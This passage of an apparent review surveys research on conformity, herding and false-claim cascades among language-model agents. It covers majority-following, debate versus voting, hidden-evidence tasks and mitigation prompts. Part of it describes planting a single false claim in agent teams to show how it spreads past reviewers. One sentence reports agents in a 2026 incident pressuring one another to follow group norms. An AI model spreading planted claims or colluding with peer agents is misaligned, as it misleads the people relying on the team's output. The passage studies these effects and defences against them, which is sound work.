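These responses can produce a tipping point. Below a certain number of initial sharers, a post stalls near where it started, and slightly above that number it reaches most of the network. When agents had five contacts on average, the proportion of initial sharers needed for a post to reach at least half the network ranged from 6% to 21% across the four posts. On a sparser network, with two contacts on average, three of the posts spread gradually. The fourth, "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", jumped to 73% of agents from an initial 1.6%. An agent with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after one of them had shared it, compared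 with at most 23% for the other posts. A post can keep spreading from a small start if each new sharer leads, on average, at least one more agent to share it.

Measuring the response once, in a large group, and applying it to every agent gives badly wrong results. An agent with about 150 contacts becomes likely to share a post when roughly 10% of them, or 15 agents, have done so. If we apply the 10% to an agent with five contacts, a single sharer is enough, and the simulated post spreads widely through every network from even the smallest start. If we apply the 15 instead, an agent with five contacts can never reach it, and the post barely spreads. Simulations that used a separate measurement for each number of contacts closely matched those in which the language model made every decision, but taking these measurements for up to 155 contacts required about two million queries per post.

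The paper acknowledges that the close match is less impressive than it sounds. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measured response fully describes their behaviour. All ran on one small model, Mistral 7B, and their prompt told them to maximise engagement, which gave them a reason to share whatever was already popular. Since they had no private signal to set aside, this was contagion, not a cascade in the sense of the 1992 model.

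### Group size and the pull of the majority

Agents can follow a majority even when no goal requires it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again, until each had chosen about ten times. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

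For nearly every model, one formula described the chance of choosing the first opinion:

1 / (1 + e^(−2βm)).

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and β is the "majority force". If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. A small lead tends to grow if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1.

Unanimity requires a stronger force β in a larger group. Even when everyone agrees (m = 1), each agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). With β = 2, that probability is 1.8%, or about one dissenter in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. For most models, the force also weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and his coauthors estimated that unanimity becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

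They compare these limits with the roughly 200 people who can form an informal human group, but no people performed the task. A group's failure to reach unanimity is also only weak evidence that its agents choose independently. For example, with β = 2, a group of 1,000 would settle with about 98% of agents on one side.

When agents choose between real opinions, they often prefer one from the start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this bias to the formula and tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels". Some groups of 50 agents could get stuck on the opinion they would normally reject. Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" converged on self-identification, but when 90% started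 with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. On energy, groups using the same model always returned to renewables.

According to the formula, with β = 2, a group can remain stuck on one opinion even if its agents would favour the other up to 74% of the time when the group is evenly split. This can happen for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Temporary agitators, which never change their opinion, can also move a group permanently. After 35 agitators joined a group of 50 and then left, the group kept the agitators' opinion. That is a large intervention, although the paper reports that fewer than 10% sufficed for some pairs.

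Here the more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely, the opposite of the result for songs, possibly because the opinion prompts contained nothing to evaluate except a list of other agents' views. A more capable model may read such a list more accurately, and may also judge lyrics more confidently when given them. The effect of group size is also unsettled. In the three models tested for it in 2026, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents.

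Large groups behave in yet another way when agents meet in pairs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) paired agents at random and had each name one of two words. Both agents gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they did not, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to say each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

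Interaction sometimes amplified the agents' initial preference, but it could also create or reverse one. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet its groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay" at first, but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

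A chance run of early matches can settle the outcome in a small group, but in a large one such runs average out and a slight bias in how agents respond to their history determines the outcome. Size alone did not make the song worlds predictable, even with 720 agents. This may be because the song counts were permanent and the first few agents supplied the whole record for those who came next, however many followed. In the naming game, all agents start together and forget old meetings. They also earn points for matching, which gives them a reason to conform that has nothing to do with evidence.

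### Central hubs and connected teams

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with correct answers, unlike choices of words or opinions. Teams of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In the centralised layouts, one agent received the others' verdicts and decided for the team. In the distributed layouts, agents exchanged verdicts with between two and six neighbours for up to ten rounds.

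With GPT-4o and the setting that usually worked best, agents were right 79% of the time when each had two neighbours, 82% when arranged around a central hub, and 85% when all were connected to each other. Agents with two neighbours took 5.1 rounds to agree, and fully connected agents took 3.4. Denser connections also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. Han and colleagues say only that the standard errors were below nine percentage points, so the differences in accuracy could be noise.

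A hub makes the team depend on one agent. When the hub and half of the other agents ran on GPT-4o and the rest ran on GPT-3.5, accuracy was 82%. It was 77% when the two models were swapped. Hubs also agreed more often with agents running on their own model (87% against 74% for the GPT-4o hub). Han and colleagues suggest that a hub is more receptive to reasoning like its own, but two copies of one model would often agree even without influencing each other.

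The experiment is weaker evidence of the models' own conformity than it appears, because a fixed formula combined the verdicts, weighting each by the agent's stated confidence and a setting for self-reliance. Even at the best setting, 0.75, six equally confident neighbours together received two thirds of the total weight, because the formula adds up their contributions. At a setting of 1, the formula gives neighbours no weight, but the prompt still showed their verdicts, so these agents were not an independent baseline.

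### Agreement through shared documents

Agents can also act alike without seeing one another. Many look up documents before they act, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song (2026) varied how many of these documents trading agents had in common. The agents traded cryptocurrencies on identical historical price data and could not communicate. As the overlap rose from none to complete, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. The agents' combined positions became more volatile, and their average profits did not systematically improve.

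Song calls this herding, but no agent copied another, so it is not herding in the sense used here. It can still reduce independent judgement as much as copying does. If agents' errors were as correlated as their actions, averaging ten agents' views would be worth about seven independent views when the agents shared no documents, and about two when they shared all of them.

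## Debate, the spread of false claims, and remedies

Agents that see only one another's choices cannot check the evidence behind them. In multi-agent debate, agents also share their reasoning. Several agents first answer a question separately, then each reads the others' responses and answers again. After a few rounds, the group usually settles on one answer by majority vote.

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the debate procedure in 2023 in the hope that agents would catch one another's errors. They reported gains for GPT-3.5 agents in arithmetic, reasoning and writing biographies, but later critics argued that the gains might come from collecting several answers rather than from discussing them. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) gives a short history of the procedure.

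In principle, debate should be less prone to cascades than the queue in the 1992 model. Every agent answers once before seeing the others' answers, so the first round records independent opinions, and agents can still change their minds later if they read a good argument. But the exchange helps only if agents judge the arguments instead of counting the answers.

### Debate compared with a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with an immediate vote on the first-round answers, using five copies of one model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent was right 72% of the time on average and the vote 77%. Debate in which every agent read all the others' answers reached 74% after two rounds and 71% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent was right 62% of the time, the vote 72%, and debate 69% after two rounds and 68% after five.

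With Qwen, debate trailed the vote after two rounds entirely because of simple arithmetic, where debate scored 76% and the vote 99%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points on those six.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief consists of a weight for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent, itself included, that gave that answer. Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each is right 60% of the time, so on average three of the five answer correctly, and the average weights become 6 and 4, which still gives a 60% chance of a right answer. Some debates drift towards the truth and others away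 from it, but an agent's expected accuracy never changes, a property that makes the process a martingale.

Debate can even make the group's vote slightly less accurate. In this example, the majority vote of the five agents is right 68% of the time before the debate and 67% after one round. The agents have all read the same answers, so they now tend to make the same mistakes.

The proof assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when identical agents all see one another. It also assumes that an agent treats every answer as one vote, regardless of the quality of the reasoning behind it, even though debate is supposed to work through that reasoning. The theorem therefore shows that debate cannot help agents that only count answers, and leaves open whether real agents do more than that. In the experiments, the average agent's accuracy stayed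 roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

Deliberate herding improved these debates. When agents had to keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 75%. Having them copy the majority 30% of the time instead raised it to 76%. The first majority was based on independent answers, so keeping it preserved information that free discussion would have lost. Both rules were still less accurate than an immediate vote, which scored 77%.

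### Ten copies of one model

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether the content of peers' reasoning helps. Ten copies of a small model answered each question over three rounds. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which contains multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. In the debate condition, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer and an instruction to reconsider. In a further control, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote.

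| Benchmark and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Right answers that turned wrong in debate | Wrong answers that turned right in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
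| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Debate never beat self-correction, although both of the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as self-correction, mostly because every agent had to read so much. Qwen did better on the mathematics problems after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the same problem. The unrelated reasoning may have contained useful methods of calculation, so it may not have been a pure distraction.

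In Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard, debate corrected a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones, but accuracy did not improve because there were more right answers to spoil. When 60% of answers are right, spoiling 12.9% of them lowers accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and correcting 18.9% of the rest raises it by 7.6. Debate did produce more agreement, with 90% of agents giving the most common answer, compared with 82% under self-correction. The result was a false consensus, in which the agents agreed more but were less accurate.

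Ministral's 70% is the most striking figure but also the least reliable. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a limit of 350 tokens (word fragments) per answer cut off most of this model's replies during debate on MMLU-Hard, so they raised the limit for that benchmark. They kept the 350-token limit for GSM-Hard, where truncated answers may therefore account for some of the damage. Still, in the 100 cases that self-correction solved and debate did not, at least one agent started with the right answer in 96, and a majority did in 56.

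All three models are small by current standards. In a preliminary check with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, agents matched the previous round's most common answer 95% of the time, more often than agents using any of the smaller models. The higher rate does not necessarily mean more conformity, because copies of a more accurate model also agree more often from the start.

### Conditions under which debate helps

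Debate fares better in theory under other assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions. In their model, agents treat peers' responses as evidence about an underlying concept that determines the answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends Choi's model by letting each agent form a private critique of what it reads. If training makes that critique lean towards the truth, expected accuracy rises with each round.

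Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two such changes in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. They drew ten candidate answers and started the debate from the five that differed most, which made it more likely that at least one agent began with the right answer. They also trained the agents to state their confidence and take others' confidence into account. Across six benchmarks and two small models, the combination beat an ordinary majority vote every time, by 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points.

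Part of that gain could come from the training or the extra candidates, since the agents in the ordinary vote had neither. But agents trained to pick the best answer without using confidence did slightly worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so confidence seems to contribute. Without such training, confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics debates, Qwen agents reported 98% confidence on average and were right 56% of the time. Agents with right answers were only 2.4 points more confident than those with wrong ones.

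### A false claim in a working team

Many teams of agents divide up a task and build on one another's work instead of debating a question. A false claim can then pass from one agent to the next as an accepted fact.

Repetition makes a claim look better supported than it is. If two agents repeat a third agent's claim in their own words, the next reader can't tell from the messages that all three versions have a single origin, and may count three findings instead of one. Eyster and Rabin's naive agents make the same mistake, and rewording makes it harder to detect.

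However, passing text along a chain does not always make it less reliable. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier responses, then wrote a new version. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score, which measures unsupported or false content on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

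The score combines a model's judgement with each claim's similarity to a list of reference facts. It therefore doesn't measure the share of claims that are false, and an agent could lower it by dropping claims that the list does not cover. Later agents would also know the topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, well enough to correct errors. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result, with false content multiplying under adversarial conditions and in densely connected teams.

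Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim, an outdated notice about a data source, in teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the claim, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work. In two frameworks where a manager coordinates the workers, a claim planted with the manager reached the whole team, but infection rates were only 10% and 16% when it was planted with a worker. Everyone reads the manager's messages, whereas the manager has to accept a worker's error before it can spread further.

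Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model of contagion. In each round, an agent that relies on the claim passes it to each of its readers with probability β and abandons it with probability δ. A claim held by only a few agents tends to spread if

βρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly its connections reinforce one another. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4. With the values fitted to this kind of layout, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, one believer would convince about 1.5 others in the next round and would have only a 2.5% chance of changing its own mind. The condition does not cover every layout. In a one-way chain, ρ is 0, yet a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last.

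These results overstate how gullible the teams were, because the claim was in one agent's standing instructions, which it had good reason to trust. When the experimenters inserted false claims as ordinary messages, the claims reached the final product in at most 12% of runs in all but one setting. They usually got through when they appeared to have official approval. Xie and colleagues add that late corrections are harder, but their measure includes the rounds affected before the correction, and that number would grow with any delay.

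Some evidence also comes from outside planned experiments. According to Soffer and colleagues, investigators of a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents reported that the agents had developed a shared group identity and strongly pressured one another to follow group norms. The report does not show that any agent set aside its own evidence, so the incident is not a measured cascade.

### Records of where a claim came from

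If repetition misleads agents because they cannot see where a claim began, a record of its origin should help. Xie and colleagues built a program that reads every message before delivery, splits it into single claims and records the source of each. If a claim contradicts one that the program has already confirmed, the program sends it back for rewriting. When the program cannot confirm or refute a claim, it either delivers the claim with a warning or checks it against a knowledge base, depending on the setting.

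The final product was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs with the lightest setting and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 4.5 times as much text per successful run as self-review.

When the program could flag claims but not block them, only 3% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2% without any protection. The program combines tracing with fact-checking, so the experiment does not show how much tracing alone would help. An agent that learns ten messages share a source might still count them as ten separate findings.

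### Voting, mixed teams and hidden evidence

Collecting every agent's answer before the agents communicate rules out a cascade, because no answer can depend on another. These answers also serve as a baseline for judging whether later discussion helped. But voting on them helps little if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Using different models can reduce that overlap, though it may bring in weaker ones. If three copies of a model are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their vote is also right 80% of the time. Three models with fully independent errors could match that if each were right just over 71% of the time. Real models fall between these extremes. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites evidence that debates among similar models can converge on a shared majority view, but also that combining repeated answers from one strong model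 can outperform a mixture of models. A simpler alternative is to give copies of one model different roles. In Choi and colleagues' tests, debate among such agents beat voting on medical questions, 84% to 82%, but did worse on mathematics.

Voting fails badly when each agent holds only part of the evidence. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) studied this in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, using a design from social psychology. Four agents had to choose where to evacuate a village. All of them knew that a mudslide had blocked the road to North Hill, which made the hill look like a poor choice. One agent knew that the river was almost level with the bridge to West City, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. The other two held separate facts which together showed that fire had closed the tunnel to East Town. The group had to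 combine these facts to see that it should walk up North Hill.

Across three versions of the task, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 1.1% of the time before talking, so a vote would almost always have been wrong. After 15 rounds of discussion, they were right 20.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for single agents given all the facts. Discussion therefore closed less than half of the gap. The agents showed the same bias as human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone knows more than what only one member knows. Nobody had told the agents that their information differed, which made them less likely to ask what the others knew.

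When every agent had all the facts, the average share of agents who were right rose from 43.3% to 68.9% after discussion. Some of that gain may have come from agents joining a correct majority. For the five other models that Li and colleagues tested, groups with the facts split among agents also did worse than single agents with all the facts. Prompts that encouraged cooperation led agents to seek agreement rather than information. Prompts that encouraged contradiction produced more varied views and better individual answers, but made it harder for the group to agree.

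When agents hold different evidence, having the software collect and pass on all their facts is safer than relying on the agents to mention them in conversation.

### Resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to give in to pressure. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured the drawbacks of such instructions. They gave 23 open-weight models scripted peers that unanimously contradicted them. "Resistance" is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and "receptivity" is how often it accepts a right answer after starting with a wrong one.

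Five of the six remedies Hussain and Nielbo tested asked for an immediate answer, and every one that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. The strongest, a prompt to reflect, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Another prompt, written to avoid this trade-off, told models to decide on the merits and favour neither side, but it still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. A prompt can make a model less likely to accept its peers' answers without giving it a new way to identify the correct ones.

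At those rates, the prompt to reflect helps on balance only if right agents face unanimous wrong peers almost twice as often as wrong agents face unanimous right ones. When peers are competent and independent, the second case is far more common. With two possible answers and agents that are each right 70% of the time, four peers who all disagree with an agent are about 13 times as likely to be right as wrong. The prompt therefore makes most sense where peers share the same errors, copy one another or may be compromised.

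Reasoning before answering was the only remedy that could improve both measures. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, mainly mathematics and the physical sciences, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. On harder science questions, which the models rarely solved, it improved one measure but worsened the other, as the prompts did. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or running a tool would help more widely, because either can supply evidence from outside the group, but they have not tested this.

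Appointing a dissenter has a similar limit. One peer who gave the right answer reduced conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and by 16 on factual questions without answer choices, but a devil's advocate who added a second wrong answer did not reliably reduce it. Even a correct dissenter may not help. Soffer and colleagues found that one gave no general protection, and Weng and colleagues found that a single dissenting opinion could make conformity worse.
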